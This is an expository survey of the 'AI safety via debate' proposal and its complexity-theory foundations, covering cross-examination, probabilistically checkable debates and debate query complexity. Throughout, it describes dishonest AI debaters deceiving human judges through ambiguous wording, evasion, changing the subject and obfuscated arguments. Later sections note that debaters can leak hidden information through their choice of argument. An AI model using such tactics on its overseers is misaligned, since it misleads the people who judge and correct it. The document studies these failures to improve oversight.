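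To see why, suppose the prover claims that a given program eventually stops. The verifier's own fixed program supplies the rules of the game, and the prover wins if the verifier accepts. The prover has a strategy that wins with high probability if the claim is true, but every strategy has only a small chance of winning if it is false. A method that answered Reif's question would therefore solve the halting problem. The game doesn't need a separate source of randomness, because each side can secretly choose a bit and the rules can depend on whether the bits match. This is a fair coin toss as long as at least one side chooses at random.

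Reif and Peterson's algorithm for two players doesn't contradict this, because it decides whether a player has a fixed strategy that always wins. Such a strategy must win however the coins land, so the algorithm can treat each coin toss as another move by the opponent and doesn't have to calculate probabilities.

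## The 2018 proposal to supervise AI by debate

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, which works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed a way to train systems on questions that are too hard for the raters. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a person judges which one won. They supported the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory in which the judge is the verifier and the AI systems are the prover and refuter.

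### The debate game

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

Neither debater has to defend a particular answer, so both may argue for the truth. After training, a debater can answer questions without a debate.

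Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each fact could change the judge's mind, so the debate should continue until one side has no reply that would help it. The judge doesn't need to hear about every beach and weather forecast, because the debaters follow only the line of argument that matters most. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, in which a novice can see who won a game between two experts without being able to judge their moves.

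The proposal depends on its central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. "AI safety via debate" treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and reports a test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters, one required to tell the truth and the other to lie, saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels from a debate. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, so having to commit to one digit evidently made lying harder.

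### The theorem

In the theorem, a polynomial-time program $H$ replaces the human judge. It reads the question $q$ and the debaters' moves, then outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions $H$ can decide depend on the number of moves, and Irving and colleagues match each case with a way of training AI systems.

| Moves | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Way of training |
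|---|---|---|---|
| none | $H(q)=1$ | P | copying people's answers |
| one | $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$ | NP | rewarding one system for answers people approve |
| two | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ | two-move games |
| polynomially many | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)=1$ | PSPACE | longer games |

The theorem concerns the last row. For every problem $L$ in PSPACE, there are a polynomial-time judge $H$ and a polynomial number of moves $n$ such that, for every question $q$,

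$$q\in L \iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots\exists x_{n-1}\; H(q,x_0,\dots,x_{n-1})=1.$$

The right-hand side means that the debater arguing "yes" can win however its opponent plays. Optimal play therefore gives the right answer.

The proof is short because it relies on a theorem about quantified formulas in Michael Sipser's textbook. $H$ translates the question into a quantified formula and referees the formula game. This shows that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Chandra and colleagues' theorem on alternation had already established this and the converse, that every problem debate can decide is in PSPACE.

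Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a judge can settle a claim about more cases than anyone could check. As a small example, suppose a debater claims there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. It must say how many lie below 64 and how many lie above. It says 18 and 14, but the second number should be 13. Its opponent contests that number, and the debater has to split the upper range in the same way. After seven halvings, it must defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime, and the judge can check that 91 is 7 times 13. Settling a dispute over the number of primes below $2^{1000}$ would take only 1,000 halvings.

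### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about alternation and does not establish anything about people. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and note that the judges in their model are limited but never make mistakes.

In the theorem, the judge is a program chosen to suit the problem, whereas a human judge already has beliefs and habits. With any fixed judge, optimal play leads to the answer that one debater can make the judge accept whatever the other says. This is the true answer only if the judge reliably follows suitable rules. The theorem shows that such rules exist for every problem in PSPACE, but not that a person would follow them. Even if a judge misreads only one transcript in a million, optimal play will lead to that transcript every time if a dishonest debater can steer the debate there.

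The theorem also assumes that the question has a formal answer. Whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on the judge, but there may be no agreed definition of a fair policy. We could define the right answer as the one the judge would accept after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Debate would then give the right answer by definition, and we couldn't use the theorem to check whether the judge's standards were good.

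The third assumption is that the debaters play optimally. In a formula game with 1,000 variables, finding the best move may mean searching through about $2^{1000}$ possibilities. Irving and colleagues don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They think the theorem shows that the debaters' abilities, rather than the judge's, could limit the system. They hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest, but admit that they have no solid argument for this. An honest debater with limited computing power may also face an obfuscated argument, which it knows is wrong but can't refute.

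Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able debaters, at least one of them truthful. Irving and colleagues had suggested using two copies of the same model, which makes the debaters equally able but doesn't make either one truthful. Whether one is truthful depends on the proposal's central claim.

### Cross-examination

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate in 2020, after finding in trials with people that dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words. For example, a debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent contests the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent contests the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list looks right by itself, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

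In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know which half is in dispute. The opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, that range has only one prime. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap, so their counts don't add up to the total.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit Barnes and Christiano with extending debate to all of NEXP in this way. In their definition, the debaters and the judge can question copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires deleting the earlier messages from the text the model receives.

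The graph problem from the first section shows why cross-examination reaches NEXP. A small circuit describes a graph with, say, $2^{100}$ points, and the prover claims that three colours are enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours. Writing out a colouring would take too long. Instead, the refuter names two neighbouring points to which the prover would give the same colour. The judge asks one copy of the prover for the colour of the first point and another copy for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so each can only answer from a colouring fixed in advance. In an ordinary debate, the prover would hear which two points were in dispute and give them different colours. If three colours aren't enough, every colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and the refuter can name that pair. Since every problem in NEXP translates into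 this one, a polynomial-time judge can decide them all.

Isolated cooperating provers also let a polynomial-time verifier decide any problem in NEXP, for a related reason. Two such provers are equivalent to one whose memory is wiped after every question, and a copy under cross-examination likewise has no memory of earlier questions. In a debate, the refuter finds the fault, but a verifier facing only cooperating provers must find it without help. With $2^{100}$ points, it would almost never find a single fault by checking neighbours at random, so Babai, Fortnow and Lund needed a much more elaborate proof.

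The refuter can do this only if it knows how the copies would answer. Barnes and Christiano assume it does, because both debaters are copies of the same model. They also worry that the game may have no stable best strategies, since a debater must agree with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to another. Then the theorem's "optimal play" would have no clear meaning in training.

*Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" differently, to mean that one debater writes out a computation and the other points to a mistake in it. Nobody questions isolated copies, so the result is about PSPACE rather than NEXP.

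### Ranking proposals by complexity class

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, extended this way of assessing debate to other training methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that a person can solve every problem in P and none outside it, that models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the person can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible on the proposal's training objective, given that strategy.

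| Class accessed | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | imitation: the model copies the person's answers |
| PSPACE | debate; amplification, in which the model copies a person who can pass further questions to the model; two related methods that train models on a person's evaluations |
| EXP | market making: one model predicts the person's final answer, and another looks for arguments that change the prediction |
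| NEXP | debate with cross-examination |
| Recursive | amplification and market making, if messages can point to stored text of any length |

These are lower bounds, and Hubinger soon revised the list after finding that ordinary amplification reaches EXP.

In Hubinger's original proof for amplification, a person receives one configuration of a program, carries out a single step, and passes the new configuration to the model. The model is optimal in the sense that it has learned to give the answer this process would eventually reach. If each configuration has to fit in a message of polynomial length, the method reaches PSPACE. With pointers, the person only needs to change the text around the program's head, so the program can use unlimited memory. Two isolated provers can also give a finite-state verifier unlimited memory by storing its tape, but the verifier has to sign each entry, whereas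 Hubinger assumes that stored text does not change.

The definition leaves out how hard it is to find an optimal model and how badly a nearly optimal one might do. The chain of steps can be exponentially long or longer. If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9 per cent and its errors are independent, it would get a chain of just 10,000 steps entirely right less than once in 20,000 attempts. Hubinger also points out that the person may be unable to verify the model's answers and can trust them only if they know the model is optimal. A higher class in the table therefore doesn't mean that a method is safer or more practical.

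Readers of the post disagreed about how literally to take it. One argued that physical machines can't solve problems outside P, so nobody can build these optimal models and the proofs don't show that real ones are safe. Another thought that complexity classes were useful only as an analogy. The classes describe how difficulty grows with input size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. For example, people can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

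### The theorems that debate papers cite

The 2018 paper's theorem is about alternation, but its only source on complexity theory is Sipser's textbook. *Debate is efficient with your time* and Chen and colleagues credit the PSPACE result to the 2018 paper, while *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea to Chandra and colleagues.

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues draws on more of the theory. It cites Shamir's theorem that IP equals PSPACE, Feige and Kilian's work on refereed games, Goldwasser and colleagues' work on delegating computation, and the PCP theorem, which says that a suitably encoded proof can be tested by reading just three of its bits, chosen at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) also cites Feige and Kilian, along with work on refereed delegation, in which a weak client pays computers to do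 the same calculation and settles disagreements between them.

Shamir's theorem shows that a judge who tosses coins and questions a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues give for debate. By this measure, the second debater adds no power. Their original argument compares debate with a single system limited to NP, but that limit applies only when the judge receives an answer and asks no questions.

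Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this in their 2023 paper. They keep the second debater because Shamir's theorem fails when the computation includes a black box, a step whose inner workings nobody can write down. For AI training, the black box is human judgement. The sum-check protocol evaluates a computation at points where the variables are neither true nor false, and we can't do this with a step such as "ask a lawyer whether this clause is clear". In a debate, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one step, and if that step is a question for the lawyer, the judge can ask it. The debate theorem still holds when everyone can consult the same black box, a property complexity theorists call relativizing.

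Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can still be enough in some cases, such as when the final result wouldn't change if a small fraction of the black box's answers were wrong. The verifier can then check just a sample of the answers. They argue that a computation based on human judgements should have this property anyway, because people make mistakes. No such method can work for every computation, since the result may depend on every answer.

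The 2018 and 2023 papers and *Debate is efficient with your time* don't cite Condon's work on log-space verifiers or the later work on debates with such verifiers. The closest connection is the 2023 paper's citation of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose verifier for P needs only logarithmic memory, but the citation is for the time their verifier saves. The limited memory discussed in the 2023 paper is that of the computation under debate, not the judge's.

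### A judge with little memory

A polynomial-time judge can remember the whole debate, but a person might not. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. They say that debate still reaches PSPACE if each statement can have polynomial length. The debaters can then restate the whole position at every move, and the judge only has to compare neighbouring statements.

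Debaters limited to short statements can't restate the whole position. If each statement has only $O(\log n)$ bits and the judge hears the debate once, the judge is a log-space verifier without coins, which can decide only problems in P. The judge can decide all of PSPACE if it has a written record of the debate to reread, or if it secretly follows one clause of the formula in each game.

The second method works only if the debaters can't guess which clause the judge is following. AI systems trained on a person's past decisions might learn which clauses that person tends to choose, so choosing the clause by rolling dice would be safer.

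Other log-space results are harder to apply to human judgement. The single-prover protocol for PSPACE starts from Shamir's theorem, so we can't assume it works with a black box. Storing a tape with isolated provers doesn't carry over directly to cross-examination either, because copies that forget everything after each question can't store a tape.

### Objections about the human judge

Some questions may not break down into steps that a judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that many judgements combine several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. This works well if the parts combine by a simple rule such as addition, as in the prime-counting example, but the researchers don't know whether it works in general.

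Chance events cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a debater simulates 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and reports heads every time. No single toss looks wrong, but the whole sequence has probability $2^{-1000}$. Irving and colleagues could not find a natural way to debate such simulations. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have both debaters contribute to each random number, so neither can choose the outcome.

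Irving and colleagues also want debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard. To stop them from saying this about every question, the judge should reward such an answer only if the debater can defend it. In a debate limited to 100 moves, for example, a player might claim that a game will take longer than that to decide. The player can prove this by holding out for 100 moves while its opponent tries to win.

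A judge may also lack the concepts that an argument needs. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The judge could still check some steps by their form. For example, someone who doesn't know what a "left adjoint" is can see that if left adjoints are unique, two left adjoints of the same thing must be identical. But Irving and colleagues doubt this is always possible, because people often reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to formal rules. A debater might also need a method of reasoning that the judge has no grounds to trust.

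Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguity even in familiar words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. The dishonest debater switched between these meanings during its argument, and the honest debater couldn't easily explain the trick in the few words allowed. Cross-examination was meant to solve this problem. Barnes and Christiano thought it helped in several examples but acknowledged that evasive answers might still defeat it.

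The team's early debates were free-form discussions of physics puzzles, and they didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team then set a goal of judges finding the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. These debates tested people rather than AI systems, but they show that an honest debater doesn't automatically have the advantage the theorem gives it.

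Judges who make systematic errors may pose the greatest difficulty. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If one debater starts with a popular falsehood, the honest debater may need to rely on facts the judge also rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, choosing better ones, avoiding questions that people judge badly, or taking a majority vote. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent when they all share the same false beliefs.

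The experiment with digits produced errors of this kind. In the debates with six pixels, the liar succeeded mostly with 8s and 9s, for instance by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues made some progress by allowing human judgements to vary at random. In their protocol, a debater predicts how likely people are to give a certain answer, and the judge can test the prediction by asking several people. This accounts for disagreement among people, but if most of them share a mistake, an accurate prediction will reproduce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge is wrong about some fixed set of questions.

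## A judge who reads only a few bits

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can still work out who won with near certainty. Their verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses $O(\log n)$ coins and reads a constant number of bits of an open debate, however long the debate is. Verifiers of this kind can decide every problem in PSPACE, which is also the limit for verifiers that read the whole debate.

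This verifier tosses its coins after the debate has ended, so it doesn't need to hide them from the players. By contrast, a log-space verifier that hears the debate only once has to pick a clause in advance and keep it secret. The coins are still essential, because without them a verifier that reads a constant number of bits can decide only problems in P.

### From a long game to a few bits

In the formula game with 1,000 variables, the players could repeat all their moves in the last two rounds, but each could misreport what the other did. Condon and colleagues instead have each player write out part of its strategy, which is a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. In each round, a player writes the smallest part of its tree that answers every challenge the opponent has made so far. An honest player's last tree therefore contains all its earlier ones.

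The verifier first reads the last tree from each player. The two trees have one path in common. If this path sets all 1,000 variables, the verifier decides by checking whether those values make the formula true. If the path is shorter, one of the players has been stalling. The verifier then picks one of the prover's earlier rounds at random and reads it with the refuter's round just before it. It rules against a player whose earlier tree isn't part of that player's last one, and rejects if the prover left the refuter's challenge unanswered.

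Suppose the claim is false and the refuter is honest. A stalling prover passes this test only in rounds where it lengthens the common path, and it can do that at most 999 times without completing the path. In a debate of 20,003 rounds, the verifier chooses among 10,000 of the prover's rounds, so it wrongly accepts with probability at most 10 per cent.

The verifier now reads only four rounds, but each may be long. To let the verifier read only a constant number of bits, the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, in which the encodings of any two different moves differ in a large fraction of places. The prover then adds a final message with a separate proof for each possible outcome of the verifier's coins. Each proof is meant to show that the original verifier would have accepted, or that the refuter encoded a move badly. The PCP theorem lets the new verifier choose one outcome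 at random and test its proof by reading a constant number of bits. The prover also has to copy the refuter's moves into this message, and the verifier compares a random bit of a copy with the original. Because of the code, a copy of a different move would differ from the original in many places.

The theorem also shows that some games are hard to evaluate even roughly. Each outcome of the coin flips determines one small test for the verifier to make, so the prover is in effect trying to pass as many tests as possible. Condon and colleagues turn this into a game on a formula, in which the prover tries to make as many clauses true as it can and the refuter tries to stop it. Estimating how many clauses the prover can guarantee is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when the estimate only has to be within a certain constant factor of the true number.

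### Shorter debates

In the 1995 construction, the players repeat earlier moves round after round. Drucker estimates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* that this at least cubes the length of the debate, even with the best modern proof systems. At that rate, a million-bit debate would grow to about $10^{18}$ bits. Drucker's own construction gives a debate only slightly longer than $s$, the size of a circuit that judges the original debate, and its verifier needs little more than $\log s$ coin flips.

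The construction uses a code that lets two people communicate interactively even when an adversary alters some of the bits they send. Mark Braverman and Anup Rao's version works even if the adversary alters nearly an eighth of the bits. In a debate, the code lets an honest refuter force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of its places from every transcript that would win for the prover. Drucker calls a debate with this property stable.

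Stability matters because of the last step, in which the prover adds a proof that it won and the verifier reads a few bits of the transcript and the proof. This test can miss a transcript one bit away from a winning one, but it has a good chance of catching one that is far away. The players might also break the rules of the code, so they hold a second debate, with only a constant number of turns, about whether a player followed them.

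### Debate query complexity

In the 1995 theorem, the verifier can read the input for free. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026, counts those reads as well, because its aim is to measure how much work debate requires of a human judge. Let $f$ be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer, 1 or 0, for each input $x$ of $n$ bits. The refuter writes bits $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ and the prover writes bits $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_k$, taking turns. A judge $M$ who tosses no coins decides $f$ if

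$$f(x)=1 \implies \forall\alpha_1\exists\beta_1\cdots\forall\alpha_k\exists\beta_k\; M(x,\alpha,\beta)=1,$$
$$f(x)=0 \implies \exists\alpha_1\forall\beta_1\cdots\exists\alpha_k\forall\beta_k\; M(x,\alpha,\beta)=0.$$

The debate query complexity of $f$, written $\mathrm{DQC}(f)$, is the smallest $\ell$ for which some judge can do this by reading at most $\ell$ bits of the input and transcript. The judge may use the bits already read to choose which one to read next. The definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or the judge's computation.

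A counting argument gives a lower bound on $\ell$, the number of bits the judge reads. Each bit can send the judge to one of two positions next, so across all possible debates it can read at most $2^\ell-1$ different positions. If $f$ depends on every bit of its input, all $n$ input bits must be among these positions, so $\ell$ must be greater than $\log n$ (base 2). For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

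### Finding one faulty gate

The upper bound comes from a debate about a circuit that computes $f$ with $s$ gates, each of which has two inputs.

1. The refuter writes down the value of every gate.
2. The prover names one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, then the refuter's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. The judge rules for the prover if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the prover named the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise, the judge rules for the refuter.

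If the right answer is "no", the refuter can write the correct values, and the prover cannot point to an error. If it is "yes", the refuter must either write 1 for the output or write a wrong value for at least one gate. The judge reads $\log s$ bits (rounded up) for the gate's number and three more, so $\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le\log s+3$.

Suppose the question is whether the string 10110110 has an odd number of 1s. It has five, so the answer is "yes". A circuit can compute this with seven gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The refuter lies about gate 3 and calculates everything else correctly from that lie.

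| Gate | Inputs | True value | Refuter's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bits 1 and 2 (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | bits 3 and 4 (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | bits 5 and 6 (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | bits 7 and 8 (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 (output) | gates 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Gates 6 and 7 also have the wrong values, but these follow from the refuter's other values. The prover therefore names gate 3, using three bits. The judge reads those three bits, the refuter's 0 for gate 3, and bits 5 and 6 of the input. Exactly one of the two input bits is 1, so gate 3 should have been 1 and the refuter loses. The judge has read six bits, whereas without a debate it would have had to read all eight bits of the input. The difference grows quickly with the length of the input. For a million bits, the circuit has 999,999 gates and the judge reads 23 bits.

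If the circuit consists of AND and OR gates, the players can instead walk down from the output to an input. The refuter chooses which branch to follow at AND gates, and the prover chooses at OR gates. The judge reads every choice and then one input bit, so it reads one more bit than the circuit's depth. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if the prover names a faulty gate.

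### Problems that need only logarithmically many reads

The paper's main theorem is that the functions with $\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le O(\log n)$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial memory when given advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length and need not be computable. For example, suppose the answer for every input of length $n$ is "yes" if the $n$-th computer program eventually stops, and "no" otherwise. No program can solve this problem without advice, but one bit of advice for each length makes it trivial.

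The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly needs only $O(\log n)$ reads starts from the 2018 theorem that debate decides PSPACE. With advice, the judge's rule becomes a circuit of polynomial size, which might have to read the whole transcript. So that the judge doesn't have to run this circuit, the refuter writes down the value of every gate when the debate ends, and the prover names a faulty one. If the circuit has $m$ gates, the judge reads $\log m+3$ bits, which is $O(\log n)$ because $m$ is polynomial in $n$. This is the paper's Cross-Examination Lemma. Using the lemma a second time wouldn't help, because a rule that reads $\ell$ bits may need a circuit of about $2^\ell$ gates, so the new judge could read $\ell+3$ bits.

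For the converse, suppose a judge reads at most $a\log n$ bits, for some constant $a$. Across all possible sequences of bits, it can look at fewer than $n^a$ places in the debate, so the players can leave out every round that contains none of these places. Later messages may depend on the missing ones, but an honest player can imagine any message its opponent might have sent in a missing round, work out its own reply, and continue from there. This works because its strategy wins against every opponent, including the imaginary one. The remaining debate has polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits, and what it finally decides. With this table as advice, a polynomial-time verifier can judge the debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

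### Are 20 bits enough?

In the protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time*, the number of bits the judge needs to read depends on the size of the judging circuit. The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem, but 20 is the lower bound.

| Gates in the judging circuit, for $n$ = 1,000,000 | Bits the judge reads |
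|---|---|
| $n$ | 23 |
| $n^2$ | 43 |
| $n^3$ | 63 |
| $n^{10}$ | 203 |

Harder problems can need larger judging circuits. Drucker notes that a problem solvable with $S$ bits of memory has a debate with a judging circuit of about $S^2$ gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. If a problem needs $10^{12}$ bits of memory, the circuit has about $10^{24}$ gates and the judge reads at least 83 bits. That is still very few, so the paper is right that the number of bits the judge reads grows slowly. But it does grow with the difficulty of the problem, and the notation $O(\log n)$ hides this growth in the constant.

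For functions outside PSPACE/poly, debate may barely reduce the number of bits the judge has to read. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits can be described by a table with about $2^\ell$ entries, and for most values of $\ell$ there are far fewer such tables than functions. As a result, for most functions of a million bits, the judge has to read all but about 20 of the bits.

For problems with efficient programs, the true figure could be close to 20, since the table gives only what one protocol achieves. Ruling this out would be very difficult. If someone showed that a specific problem in P needs at least $\log n+6$ reads, the bound $\mathrm{DQC}(f)\le\log s+3$ would imply that its circuits need at least $8n$ gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for such a problem is about $5n$. Such a result would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, even though it means only 26 reads for a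 million-bit input. The paper suggests that this might be a new way to prove circuit lower bounds, because a researcher would only have to study what the judge needs to read, but it adds that this may be just as hard as studying circuits directly.

### Why coins do not remove the lower bound

The paper also proves that if $f$ depends on its whole input, a judge who tosses coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 must read at least $\log n-3$ bits. For a million-bit input, this means at least 17. This seems to contradict the 1995 theorem, in which a constant number of bits is enough.

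In the earlier example of whether a string has an odd number of 1s, the 1995 verifier can read a million input bits, count the 1s itself and ignore the debate. None of those reads count under the 1995 measure, but DQC would count all million. The 1995 measure suits a short question that leads to a long argument. DQC is better when reading the input is much of the work, as when the question is whether a large program contains an error.

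The proof of the lower bound uses pairs of inputs that differ only in one bit $i$ and have different answers. For each pair, the prover plays as it honestly would on the "yes" input, and the refuter plays as it honestly would on the "no" input. An honest winner could have produced the resulting transcript on either input, so the judge can distinguish the two only by reading bit $i$. A judge without coins who makes fewer than $\log n-3$ reads can reach fewer than $n/8$ of the input bits. It therefore gives the same verdict on both inputs in at least 7/8 of the pairs. It is wrong on one input in each of these pairs, which is at least 7/16 of all cases. Coins can't improve this average, because a judge with coins is a random choice among judges without them.

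Coins can also replace the bits that specify where the judge should look, which make up 20 of the 23 bits in the faulty-gate debate about a million bits. The 1995 verifier uses coins to choose the place. This works because its proofs spread every error over many places, so a random one is likely to reveal it. But coins can't save many bits when input reads count too. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that if a judge with coins reads $q$ bits in a debate of $k$ rounds, a judge without coins needs fewer than $q+\log(2k+n)+10$ bits. The players write out a majority vote among many judges without coins, and the new judge checks one gate of that calculation.

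### Reading little and remembering little

A judge who reads only $O(\log n)$ bits needs only that much memory to store them. But a judge with little memory can still read many bits. Gezer's finite-state verifier, for example, has constant memory but reads the prover's reports at every step of the computation.

| Main limit on the judge | Memory | Reading the debate | Coins | Problems it can decide |
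|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading, not counting the input | polynomial | a constant number of bits, anywhere | $O(\log n)$ | PSPACE |
| reading, counting the input | $O(\log n)$, plus advice | $O(\log n)$ bits, anywhere | none | PSPACE/poly |
| logarithmic memory | $O(\log n)$ | all of it, once | $O(\log n)$, hidden | PSPACE |
| constant memory | constant | all of it, once | a constant number, hidden | P |

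To read so little, the judge needs a written record that can be opened at any point. In the example with eight bits, the refuter gives the value of gate 3 before the prover names that gate, so a judge who heard the debate only once would have to remember the value of every gate.

For a judging circuit with $10^{18}$ gates, the refuter has to write a record of $10^{18}$ bits, or 125,000 terabytes, and the judge reads only 63 of those bits. The theorem assumes that the debaters can produce a record this long, just as the 2018 theorem assumes that they have unlimited computing power.

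The judge must also know which two gates feed the one the prover names. If the circuit is regular, a short program can work this out. In the version with advice, the judge may have to look it up in a table. With $10^{18}$ gates, the entry for a single gate would take about 120 bits, nearly twice the 63 that DQC counts. The judge also has to trust the table, since neither debater has proved it correct.

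The lemma needs the judge's rule written out as a circuit, so it doesn't apply directly to a human judge. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works, or when the debate depends on human values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, counts how many times human judgement is consulted instead of how many bits are read.

One advantage of limiting a judge's reading rather than its memory is that this restricts how much unrelated information a debater can pass to the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often reveal something unrelated to the question through its choice among several correct arguments. In the debates they study, small disclosures in each round can add up in proportion to the number of rounds, without changing who wins. A judge who hears the whole debate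 is exposed to all of them. In the faulty-gate debate, if the refuter has falsified several gates, the prover could also send a message through its choice of gate, but with a million gates that message could hold at most 20 bits.

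## Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem that debate can decide PSPACE assumes optimal play, but an honest AI system with limited time and hardware may be unable to find its winning moves. Giving both sides equal computing power doesn't solve this, because building a false argument can take far less work than finding its flaw.

### One flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often give what they call an obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is correct and neither debater knows which step is wrong.

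A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test that doesn't find the factors shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know this. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. In one version of the argument, it splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of RSA-2048 into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. If it guesses at each of about 1,024 halvings, it reaches the factor with probability about $2^{-1024}$. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor and choose the range that contains it every time.

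The honest debater could instead prove that the quick test is reliable. Its opponent can then reply that this proof must contain an error, though it can't say where. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could still settle this case, because an error in such a proof should be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

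They also give a general recipe, which works even in pure logic, for defending a false statement $F$. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$ then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, and a debater who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can split the claim "$A$" in the same way with another statement $B$, into "if $B$ then $A$" and "if (if $B$ then $A$) then $A$". If $A$ is false, exactly one of the new claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false. An honest debater can say only that each claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

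Honest arguments can be long, so a judge can't distrust an argument just for its length. In the physics debates, two honest arguments each contained about 30 statements when less than half of the argument had been written out. The two sides differed by at most about four percentage points on the statements at the end of a branch, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a statement to favour the honest side.

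Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Such an argument is either small or so robust that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are. For debaters limited to polynomial time, they put the limit at the class MA, a version of NP in which the polynomial-time program that checks a short certificate can toss coins. MA lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to be much smaller. Experts also know many things through experience that they can't turn into an argument a layperson could check, and Barnes and Christiano expect the same of AI systems.

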